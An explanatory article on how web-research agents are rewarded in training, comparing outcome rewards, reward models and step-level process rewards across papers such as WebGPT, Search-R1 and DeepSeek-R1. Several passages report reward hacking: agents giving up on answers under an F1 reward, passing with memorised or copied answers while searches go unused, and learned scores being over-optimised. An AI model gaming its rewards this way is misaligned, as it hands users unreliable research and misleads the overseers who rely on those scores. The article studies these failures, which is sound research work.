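# Rewarding browsing quality: can a learned reward favour efficient, well-sourced web research?

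## How a web-research agent is rewarded

A web-research agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine and a page reader instead of relying on memory alone, and it usually cites its sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents as "deep research" products. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question many times, each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about what the reward should measure.

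### From question to cited answer

Suppose an agent is asked in what year a certain bridge reopened after repairs. It writes a little reasoning, issues a query and reads the results. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent two tools. A search tool returns the top ten results as short snippets with their addresses, and a visit tool fetches the text of a single page. The agent opens a promising page, finds the relevant passage, and then either searches again or writes its answer. Earlier agents had a separate command for each step. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), for example, the model could search, click a link, find text on a page, quote it as a reference and finish. Long reports involve more stages, and *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into planning, turning the plan into queries, exploring the web and writing the report.

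The full record of one attempt is a trajectory: every query, page opened, quotation and piece of reasoning, and the final answer. In symbols,

τ = (z₁, a₁, o₁, …, z_T, a_T, o_T, y)

where z is a piece of reasoning, a is an action such as a search, o is whatever the tool returned, and y is the answer at the end. Luo and colleagues put the usual length at anywhere from several rounds of retrieval to over a dozen. It can run much longer: Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, let two models make up to 150 tool calls in one of their experiments.

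### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to reward an agent is to check its final answer against an answer key. Developers can generate training questions automatically by following links in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), then making the names and dates vaguer so that the questions are hard to look up. They know the right answer because they started from it. A trajectory that ends in that answer gets 1 and any other gets 0. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. Many teams use a judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, to decide whether "reopened in spring 1998" matches "1998". *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a two-stage version, in which a fast judge grades everything and passes the doubtful cases to a second model. A judge can also check the output against a list of written criteria and return the share that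 the output meets, which is called a rubric reward.

Many research questions have no key. If a user asks for the best arguments for and against a congestion charge, nobody can write down the one correct string in advance. What people can do is read two answers and say which they prefer. A reward model is a model that developers train on such choices to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and its score then serves as the reward. The standard version gives each output a single score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

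P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all the pairs that people have compared. Only the gap between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters would therefore probably choose an answer with a score of 3 over one with a score of 1, but a score of 3 doesn't mean that the answer is good.

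Raters' judgments are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took unusual care with their hired raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. They were comparing summaries of short Reddit posts, which a rater can read in full in a minute.

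### Two ways to use a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The agent produces n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. This leaves the agent's weights unchanged, but it takes more computing time because the agent attempts every question n times. It can also only pick from what the agent already produces.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it can carry the model to behaviour that it would almost never have shown at the start. This is its appeal and also its danger, because a reward model is reliable only on outputs that resemble the ones people compared. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for an output y to a prompt x as

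R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the output's probability under the model being trained, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets how heavily drift from the starting model counts. If training has made an output ten times more likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that output loses about 0.23 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which gives the KL penalty its name. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

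Lambert reports that most systems trained on human feedback still use a KL penalty in 2026. Search agents vary more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes DAPO, a method that drops the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

### Grading on a curve

A raw reward does not tell the algorithm much. Getting an easy question right is unremarkable, while getting a hard one right is worth learning from, so the algorithm needs some idea of what to expect. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model to predict the reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, does without it. The agent attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm grades each attempt against the others:

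A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

R_i is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group, and A_i is the resulting advantage. Suppose an agent tries the bridge question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, and it caps how much any single update can change these probabilities.

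Standard GRPO applies one advantage to everything the agent wrote in a trajectory, which excludes the text of the web pages. A pointless search in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the search that found the answer. Luo and colleagues designed their method to avoid this. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the numerator is zero for all of them. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward provides no training signal for that question.

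GRPO is common among search agents but not clearly the best choice. Lin and colleagues list it with PPO and Reinforce++ as the main algorithms. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO and the much older REINFORCE on the same search task, and found GRPO the least stable in training. But the final accuracies were close, averaging 43.3% for GRPO, 43.7% for REINFORCE and 42.2% for PPO over seven sets of questions.

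### What the number stands in for

The reward is supposed to capture research quality, meaning a correct and fair answer that is supported by good sources and found efficiently. No existing tool can measure this directly from a trajectory, so developers use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as the number of citations, the length of the answer or the number of searches. A reward model is also a proxy, though a more elaborate one. Stiennon and colleagues turned to human preferences because the automatic scores then used for summaries, which counted overlapping words, were "rough proxies" for what they cared about. Lambert describes the reward models that came out of this work as proxy objectives too.

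Browsing quality is hard to measure directly, partly because checking the evidence takes so much work. A checker has to follow each claim's citation, find the passage, and decide whether it supports the claim and whether the page is trustworthy. For a long report, that is close to doing the research again. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that no current benchmark audits this chain from end to end. Other difficulties would remain even with a larger budget. Fairness depends on what the answer leaves out, and the omitted material may appear nowhere in the trajectory. Waste is hard to identify even afterwards, because a search that found nothing may have ruled out a wrong path. Luo and colleagues similarly say that a single search has no well-defined correctness of its own, because it might find direct evidence, find an indirect clue, or merely narrow the field.

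Citation support measures whether the cited page backs the claim attached to it. Onweller and colleagues distinguish it from two weaker tests: whether the link works and whether the page is about the right topic. Across the eleven commercial models they tested, more than 80% of citations led to a relevant page, but the share whose page supported the specific claim ranged from 39% to 77%, depending on the model.

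Source quality is whether the cited page deserves to be believed. A page can fully support a claim and still be wrong. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, the site's reputation, and whether a reader can tell who wrote and who owns the page. The measures go somewhat beyond believability, since they also include relevance to the question and a layout free of intrusive advertising. Source quality differs from citation support because none of the eight measures depends on what the agent's answer claimed.

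### Three correct answers

The choice of proxy matters a lot, as an invented example illustrates. In the example, three trajectories all answer the bridge question with the right year.

- Trajectory A makes 4 searches and cites 2 good pages, both of which support its claims.
- Trajectory B makes 30 searches and cites 15 pages, of which 5 support its claims.
- Trajectory C makes 1 search, finds nothing useful, guesses, and cites no page at all.

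The table gives each trajectory's raw score under four possible rewards. The number in brackets is the GRPO advantage the trajectory would receive if these three trajectories made up the whole group.

| Reward | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | Three-way tie |
| Citation count | 2 (−0.55) | 15 (+1.40) | 0 (−0.85) | B |
| Fewest searches | 4 (+0.59) | 30 (−1.41) | 1 (+0.82) | C |
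| Share of citations that support their claims | 100% (+1.34) | 33% (−0.27) | 0% (−1.07) | A |

The model learns nothing from this group if only correctness is rewarded. If a fourth attempt had given the wrong year, A, B and C would each have received an advantage of +0.58, and training would have encouraged the lucky guess as much as the careful research. Rewarding citation count discourages A, the trajectory most users would want, because its two citations are below the group's average. Rewarding fewer searches encourages A, but it encourages C more.

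The last row gives the intuitive ranking, but this depends on how C is scored. C has no citations, so its share is zero divided by zero, and a designer has to choose a value for it. The table uses 0%. If the designer chose 100% because C made no unsupported citations, C would tie with A. Rewarding the number of supporting citations instead of their share would put B back on top by five to two.

Even the share of supporting citations does not measure source quality. A would still score 100% if its two good pages were replaced with two advertising sites that copied the year from each other.

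Researchers take four main views on rewarding web-research agents. The first is to reward only the final answer and let the agent choose how to search. The second is to score the search itself, as Luo and colleagues do by crediting the step at which each needed fact first appears. The third is to score the evidence behind each claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) does this by adding a citation-based bonus for trajectories that already have the right answer. The fourth is that an agent will eventually game any learned score, so that with enough training the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

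## The case for rewarding only the finished answer

The simplest of the four views is that developers should reward the answer and leave the search to the agent. Most people who use a research agent want the answer and have little interest in the queries behind it. They are better served by an odd search that finds the right answer than by an orderly one that doesn't. Any extra term in the reward, such as a bonus for opening more pages, reflects the designer's theory of good research, and training will push the agent to follow that theory even where it is wrong.

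### Why not grade the steps?

Grading steps takes more work than grading an answer, because a trajectory with a dozen searches needs a dozen judgments instead of one. Each of those judgments is also open to dispute. Suppose an agent looking for the date a bridge reopened searches for the company that repaired it. The search might be a detour, or it might turn up a press release with the date. A rater can't tell which until the results come back, and perhaps not until the agent has used them.

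Developers can have a separate model score every step, but *Beyond Outcome Rewards: Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this requires more computation and makes training depend on how good and how well calibrated the scorer is. The paper concedes this even though it favours step-level credit.

An agent rewarded only for its final answer may also find better ways to search than its designers would have thought of. Lin and colleagues say that early search agents, which relied on hand-written prompts or on imitating examples, had limited ability to discover good strategies for themselves. The best-known evidence of such discovery comes from mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later revised) describes a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek's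 researchers suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would restrict what the model could explore. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try alternative approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which are trained to score intermediate steps, and abandoned them. It gave these reasons:

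- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may be poor, and labels from people do not scale.
- A learned scorer of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models good at picking the best of several responses, but judged the benefit small relative to the extra computation they required in large-scale training. It also wrote that its failure with these models did not mean the approach could not work.

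These reasons don't all apply equally well to web research. Steps are much easier to define for a search agent, because every query and page visit is a separate command. They are probably harder to judge, because one can check whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, but there is no such test for a search. The worry about hacking applies to any learned scorer, including one that grades only final answers, so DeepSeek used no learned scorer for its reasoning tasks. For general requests with no checkable answer, it used a reward model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer training on that signal could lead to hacking. The hacking argument therefore supports answer-only rewards only where a fixed rule can check the answer.

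### WebGPT: rewarding an answer that has no key

OpenAI's WebGPT is the classic attempt to reward the finished answer when no answer key exists. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They first collected about 6,000 demonstrations in which people answered questions using the same text-based browser as the model. A model trained to imitate these demonstrations could browse and write cited answers, but imitation alone was unlikely to make it much better than the people it copied. The researchers therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of them and kept the rest for evaluation.

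The reward model's input was the question, the answer and the references, which were passages the agent had quoted while browsing. The input did not include the browsing itself, so two trajectories that ended with the same quotations and the same text got the same score, even if one took 10 actions and the other took 90.

Comparing two answers took a rater about ten minutes, so the full set represents something like 3,600 hours of work. The raters were contractors, usually with an undergraduate degree or more, and five of them supplied around half of all the data. For each answer in a pair, the full procedure asked the rater to

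1. read the answer and its references;
2. rate how trustworthy those references were;
3. mark each claim with how well it was supported and how relevant it was to the question.

The rater then compared the two answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, useful information and coherence, and gave an overall rating on a five-point scale. The instructions listed unsupported information as the first factor to weigh, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question.

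Raters judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim, which Nakano and colleagues considered easier and less subjective than researching independently whether it was true. The researchers recognised that this gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing. Because raters compared the evidence as well as the answers, WebGPT is not a pure case of rewarding the answer.

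Nakano and colleagues used only the overall rating in training, and merged "much better" with "better". They had tried making the reward model predict some of the other labels as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on comparisons held back for testing. That result gives the answer-only view some support, because raters' detailed judgments about sources and claims seemed to add little to their final verdict. But the test was limited. For most of the project, the detailed steps were compulsory in only a tenth of the comparisons, so the reward model may have had few labels to learn from. The experiment also measured how well the reward model predicted raters' preferences, not whether the extra labels would have produced a model that did better research.

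Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other had a preference. Stiennon and colleagues found similar rates for much shorter texts, so these rates are respectable for a ten-minute task with two sets of sources to read.

The reward model worked better as a filter than as a training signal. In tests of their largest model, Nakano and colleagues found that raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by the reward model, to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. Raters preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning to the imitation model's answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone. Best-of-n probably did better partly because it lets the system try many more websites before the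 reward model picks an answer. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, which may have made it easier to over-optimise with reinforcement learning.

The best-of-64 system performed well for its time. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, where a perfect imitator would be expected to score 50%. A separate group of raters, who saw its answers without citations, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit replies 69% of the time. It did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, where 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative.

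### What the reward taught about browsing

WebGPT's reward did not favour short searches. During reinforcement learning, the researchers drew the maximum number of browsing actions at random from 20 to 100, and in the main evaluations it was 100. With best-of-64, a single answer can take 64 complete browsing sessions and up to 6,400 actions.

The training of Nakano and colleagues' model shows how little a model can learn about search from an answer-based reward. After each browsing session, they had the model write 15 additional answers from the same quotations, each scored separately. They did this because they had noticed that the answering stage explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing stage, despite involving far fewer steps. Writing another answer from quotations already collected is also much quicker than browsing again. The change roughly doubled how much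 the model learned from a given amount of experience.

Browsing accounted for less than half of the variation in the score, so in a session of 50 actions, each action would account for less than 1% on average. A query that found an excellent source could still get a low score because the model then wrote a muddled paragraph. Enough attempts will average this noise out, but every attempt requires another browsing session. The model wrote 16 answers for every browsing session, so it got far more practice at writing than at searching.

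### Answers that a program can check

In 2025 many researchers moved to questions with short, known answers, which needed neither raters nor a reward model. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted DeepSeek's approach to search. Their outcome reward required an exact match with the known answer and gave no credit for good queries or relevant pages. They avoided a learned reward model for the same reasons as DeepSeek, and kept advice about how to solve problems out of their prompt to see what the agent would learn by itself. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per query. It trained on real Google queries and on "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from more than one page.

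Jin, Zeng and colleagues then tested it on seven question sets, five of them new to the agent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent averaged 43.1% correct. The same model scored 18.1% without searching and 30.4% when a fixed program ran one search and gave it the results. Reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 27.6%, so most of the improvement came from learning to search and to use the results. The agent also made more searches as training went on, although the reward did not count them. The researchers excluded the retrieved text from the training update, and when they left it in, the average fell to 34.3%.

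Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO to train models to combine reasoning with search, again without examples of good reasoning steps to copy.

In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, several of Search-R1's researchers tested a small reward for successful retrieval (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). They added a bonus of 0.1 when the agent got the answer wrong but had retrieved a passage containing the right one. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, from 43.4% to 41.9% in one and from 38.9% to 34.0% in the worst. In the fourth, it rose from 38.2% to 38.5%. They concluded that the outcome reward already gives the agent enough reason to write good queries.

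That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. Only wrong answers could receive the bonus, so it narrowed the gap in reward between wrong and right answers. A bonus applied to every trajectory, or to the search that found the passage, might have a different effect.

Another of their experiments supports the answer-only view more directly. When they replaced the search engine with one that returned random text, the agent learned to stop searching. With a weak engine that matched keywords, it searched often and inefficiently. The agent adjusted its searching to the usefulness of the results, though the researchers had written no rule for this.

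This adjustment does not remove all waste. Xu and colleagues also counted searches when they compared training algorithms. On questions that need only one fact, the agents trained with PPO and REINFORCE were both right 52.0% of the time, but the PPO agent averaged 1.96 searches per question and the REINFORCE agent averaged 1.02. An outcome reward gives both habits the same score, so which one the agent learns can depend on the algorithm.

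### From string rules to an AI judge

Exact match is harsh. If the key is "2" and the agent answers "second", it earns nothing. Many developers therefore switched to the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the key, and R is the share of the key's words that appear in the agent's answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Xu and colleagues found that agents trained with F1 as the reward sometimes stopped answering. The number of questions they answered fell sharply, while their accuracy on those they did answer stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the agent loses nothing by giving up. But exact match also gives zero in both cases, so this does not explain why training was less stable under F1. The fix was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searches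 and another 0.1 if it never answers.

| Reward used in training | Exact-match accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% |
| F1 with the two penalties | 42.9% | 52.5% |

These are averages over seven question sets for a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent trained on plain F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when both were scored on F1. Supporters of simple rewards could reasonably cite this as evidence for their view, because the reward's loophole was visible in a basic statistic and two small penalties closed it. However, the repaired reward no longer scored only the answer, since one of the penalties concerned searching.

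Scoring answers by counting matching words also produces errors that no penalty can fix. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. When the answer key was "2 June 1943", the wrong answer "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 because two of the three words matched. When the key was "the Trojan side", the correct answer "Trojans" scored zero. An agent trained on such scores can therefore earn more reward for a near miss than for a correct paraphrase.

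Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with an AI judge that checked the answer against the key, and this worked substantially better in training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cost a fifth as much as the one they used for testing, but the two agreed on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. The researchers examined the 28 disagreements by hand and found the cheaper judge wrong in 15 and the more expensive one wrong in 13. An even cheaper judge did about as well in training. Deciding whether two short answers match seems to be easy for a language model, and much easier than deciding whether an answer is true.

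The judge was one of several changes. Wan and colleagues also switched from GRPO to RLOO, a related algorithm that always learns from fresh attempts, cleaned up the training questions, and let the agent recover from errors such as a badly formatted command. Together, these changes raised average accuracy over ten sets of questions from 61.4% to 71.1%. The original Search-R1 agent scored 50.9% in the same tests with the live web available. That comparison is weak evidence about rewards, because Search-R1 had trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while Wan and colleagues' agents had trained on the live web.

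Outcome rewards still require work to clean the training questions. Wan and colleagues used a stronger model to look for questions that were ambiguous, badly formed or paired with a wrong answer, and discarded 62% of their original training questions and 39% of a newer, harder set. They then ran the agent 256 times on each remaining question and kept those it answered correctly in 2.5% to 50% of attempts, or 2.5% to 10% for the harder set, which left 5,512 questions. Nobody had to label individual search steps, but a person or model had to check the answer keys, because errors in a key make the reward inaccurate.

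Researchers disagree about whether to add even a small reward for correct formatting. Wan and colleagues found that it had almost no effect, but in Jin, Yoon and colleagues' experiments it raised one small model's score from 30.3% to 38.9%. The results probably differ because that small model had no previous training in following instructions and needed help to issue valid search commands, while Wan and colleagues began with a model that could already do so.

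### Outcome rewards in late 2026

Most published methods for training search agents still mainly reward a correct final answer. *ARBOR* (June 2026), which argues for scoring the search as well, says that the field relies "almost exclusively" on outcome rewards plus a penalty for bad formatting. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) uses a typical recent design. An answer that matches the key exactly gets 1. Otherwise, an AI judge compares it with the key and returns 0 or 1. Each invalid action subtracts 0.01.

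Newer designs often add small terms around this core, and two papers from October 2026 use them differently. *Long-MDR* (2026) has a judge score the answer anywhere between 0 and 1, then subtracts penalties for repeating searches or for reasoning at length without doing anything. *LexiHorizon* (2026) also penalises repetition, but adds a limited bonus for search effort, because an agent may need to word a query several ways to find the right page. The bonus is multiplied by the accuracy reward, so an agent with a completely wrong answer cannot earn it by searching more. Both designs put correctness first, but they reflect different views on whether agents need more encouragement to keep searching or to stop.

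More recent evidence weakens the case for strictly outcome-only training. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 14,000 questions and varied only the reward. Rewarding the answer alone gave an average F1 score of 51.25 across seven question sets. Adding credit for each search that retrieved needed evidence raised this to 54.34, with a larger gain of 4.81 points on multi-hop questions. They also tried rewarding the model when a retrieved page contained the right answer, and this helped, although a similar signal had failed for Jin, Yoon and colleagues. Huang and colleagues credited the retrieval whether or not the final answer was correct, which suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with how the bonus was given than with rewarding retrieval in general.

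The three-point lead is modest, and the best version of the method needs training questions for which the designers already know the supporting passages. Defenders of outcome rewards can also argue that larger models might learn to search well when rewarded for the answer alone. All these comparisons use small models, and DeepSeek found that its small models barely improved under reinforcement learning while its large ones improved a great deal. None of the experiments described here tests whether the same is true of search agents.

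### Right answers reached the wrong way

The main objection to this view is that a right answer can come from a guess or a shortcut. *ARBOR* contrasts an agent that reasons carefully through targeted searches with one that stumbles onto the answer after pointless detours, and an outcome reward gives both the same score.

Supporters reply that training depends on average rewards. Suppose that guessing the year the bridge reopened works 2% of the time and careful searching works 60% of the time. In a thousand attempts at each, guessing earns about 20 rewards and searching earns about 600. Some lucky guesses receive credit, but the agent still learns to search. Designers can strengthen this effect by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess.

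The reply largely answers the concern about luck, but developers also prefer hard questions, where luck matters more. Wan and colleagues kept some questions that their agent answered correctly in only 2.5% of attempts. If a guess has a 2% chance of being right, most of the rewards on such a question could come from guessing.

Averaging does not solve the problem of a shortcut that works reliably. The agent may remember the answer from its original training and run a search without using the results, or it may copy the first page it finds, which happens to be right for most of the training questions. These habits earn as much reward as careful research and sometimes take less effort. Supporters of scoring the evidence have since measured how common such shortcuts are. Defenders can fairly say that a method that keeps producing right answers is a good method, whatever it looks like, as long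 as users ask the kind of question the agent trained on. This argument is less convincing when a user wants to check the answer or asks about something recent or obscure, where memory fails and the first page is wrong. The exact-match reward in *Search-R1* gives full marks to a correct answer with no sources.

The larger limitation is the need for an answer key. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are concrete and have few valid answers, while real users often ask abstract questions with many possible answers of varying quality. DeepSeek likewise found that judging answers against a key worked well for short answers but did not extend easily to long or open-ended writing. To reward only the finished answer to an open question, a developer has to train a reward model on people's preferences, roughly as WebGPT's designers did. DeepSeek and the Search-R1 researchers had been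 trying to avoid that kind of learned reward model.

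## The case for scoring the search itself

One argument for scoring the search is about training, since a single score at the end of dozens of steps does not identify which step helped. The other is about trust, since users who cannot check an answer are safer relying on a process that someone can inspect. Most of the experiments address the training argument.

### One score for dozens of steps

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards: Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions about obscure facts on the web. Before reinforcement learning, the agent took about 38 turns per question and got 11.7% right. If it finds the right page on turn 30 but misreads it on turn 37, an outcome reward scores the whole attempt 0, and standard GRPO then makes both the good search and the misreading less likely.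 As with lucky guesses, these mistaken penalties for good searches should average out over many attempts, but each additional attempt takes dozens more searches and page visits.

Luo and colleagues looked for signs of success earlier in the search. Each of their training questions came with a list of the facts needed to answer it. They sampled eight attempts at each of 320 questions and had a judge measure the share of listed facts each attempt found. Successful attempts found a median of 42% and failed ones 26%, and the successful attempts were ahead from the early searches onwards. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on the outcome alone, its answers improved, but it made far fewer tool calls and the share of needed facts it found did not rise steadily, so it seems to have been learning to stop early. That isn't inevitable, since Search-R1's agent learned to search more under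 a similar reward.

### A process that people can inspect

The argument about trust comes from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. It defines process-based systems as those built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and outcome-based systems as those built on end-to-end optimisation, with supervision of the final result.

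People often trust a result because they understand how someone produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its parts were well understood too. Ought applies the same idea to literature reviews. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements can't easily tell whether a summary of the evidence is right, but can check that the reviewer

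1. clarified the question, including what kind of supplement and what benefit;
2. searched for candidate studies;
3. asked of each study whether it addressed the question, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias was acceptable;
4. discarded the studies that failed any of these tests;
5. summarised the rest, or relaxed the question and searched again if none remained.

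Ought argues that supervising the process has two benefits. It helps with tasks where outcomes are unavailable, such as forecasting over decades or deciding policy. It also keeps systems from gaming outcome measures, which are proxies that cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good. A capable enough system trained on such a proxy will eventually exploit the difference. If people instead understand each component and have reasons to think it will do its job, the system has what Ought calls "safety by construction".

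WebGPT falls between process-based and outcome-based training. A fully process-based version would train separate models to write queries, extract passages and summarise them, each using human demonstrations or feedback for that task. WebGPT had a similar structure, but it learned to write whichever queries led to highly rated answers.

Ought concedes that the historical evidence is mostly against scoring steps. Training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and in vision and language such systems replaced more structured ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ought's post thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. In mathematics, the evidence for scoring steps looked better for a time. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on judgments of individual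 steps was much more reliable than one trained on outcomes, but OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

Ought also wants supervisors to judge a step before they know how it turned out. In its example of a business adviser, the process-based version learns from actions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, while the outcome-based version learns from those that look good in hindsight. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that this idea is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

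Most process rewards for search score each step after the fact, based on what a query returned or whether the agent came closer to an answer the designers already knew. This can help with training, but in Ought's terms it is still outcome supervision, applied to smaller and more frequent outcomes. A better benchmark score after training on such a reward therefore doesn't show that the agent is safer to rely on.

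### Asking a model to score each step

One natural definition of a good step is a step that makes a right answer more likely. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRINTS*, measured this by brute force. They stopped an agent partway through a question, had it finish M times from the same point, and recorded the share m of those attempts that ended in the right answer. The score of step t is

g_t = (m_t − m_{t−1}) × M/2

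The paper used M = 8 attempts at each point. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed when started just before a search, and six of eight succeed when started just after it. The success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the search scores +2. If a search instead sends the agent after the wrong person and successes fall from six to two, it scores −2.

Running eight attempts from every step is far too slow for everyday use, so Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the score, using about 2,000 pairs of better and worse steps. The agent then applies best-of-n at every step, proposing four possible next steps and taking the one the model scores highest.

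Average accuracy rose from 29.5% to 38.8% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, and from 62.9% to 66.8% for Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already trained for long searches. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.0% to 44.0% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Some of the gain might come from having four steps to choose between. When the agent chose among them by its own confidence, Qwen3-32B improved to 32.8% but Tongyi DeepResearch fell to 55.0%, so the trained scorer added something that this rule did not.

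Long trajectories are hard for the scorer as well as the agent. Lee and colleagues trained their scorer to keep a running summary of the search. Qwen3-32B averaged 47.2% on an easier selection of questions with this scorer, and 39.5% when the scorer read the full history instead.

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) scores the query instead of the whole step. A query gets 1 if it is both novel and useful, and 0 otherwise. It is novel if the documents it returns do not overlap too much with those from earlier searches, which a fixed rule can check. It is useful if its purpose was necessary and the results contain the information the query was meant to find. A language model that is given the correct answer judges usefulness.

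In one example, the agent must name the American actor born on 15 February 1914 who stars in the film *An Annapolis Story*. It first searches for who stars in the film. The results list John Derek, Diana Lynn and Kevin McCarthy, so the query scores 1. The second query is "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", and the search engine returns a Californian politician born in 1965. The query is novel but doesn't find the actor, so it scores 0. The agent wrongly concludes that McCarthy can't be the answer. With the query "birthdate of Actor Kevin McCarthy", the agent finds the right man, and the query scores 1.

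Wen and colleagues combine these scores with the correctness of the answer:

- If the answer is right, R = max(1 − γ × low-scoring queries, φ_min).
- If the answer is wrong, R = min(γ × high-scoring queries, φ_max).

Here γ is the value of one query, and φ_min and φ_max limit how much the queries can change the reward. The full reward adds a small term for correct formatting. The table sets γ at 0.1 for illustration, assumes that neither limit applies, and treats three versions of the McCarthy search as a GRPO group.

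| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the politician and gives a wrong answer | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| Finds the politician, then the actor, and answers correctly | 0.9 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Finds the actor at once and answers correctly | 1.0 | +0.83 | +0.71 |

An outcome reward gives the two successful searches the same score, while this reward scores the search without the detour higher. But it still gives each trajectory a single number. In the middle row, the query that found the politician gets the same +0.58 as the query that found the actor. A reward can therefore reflect the quality of the process without identifying which steps deserve credit.

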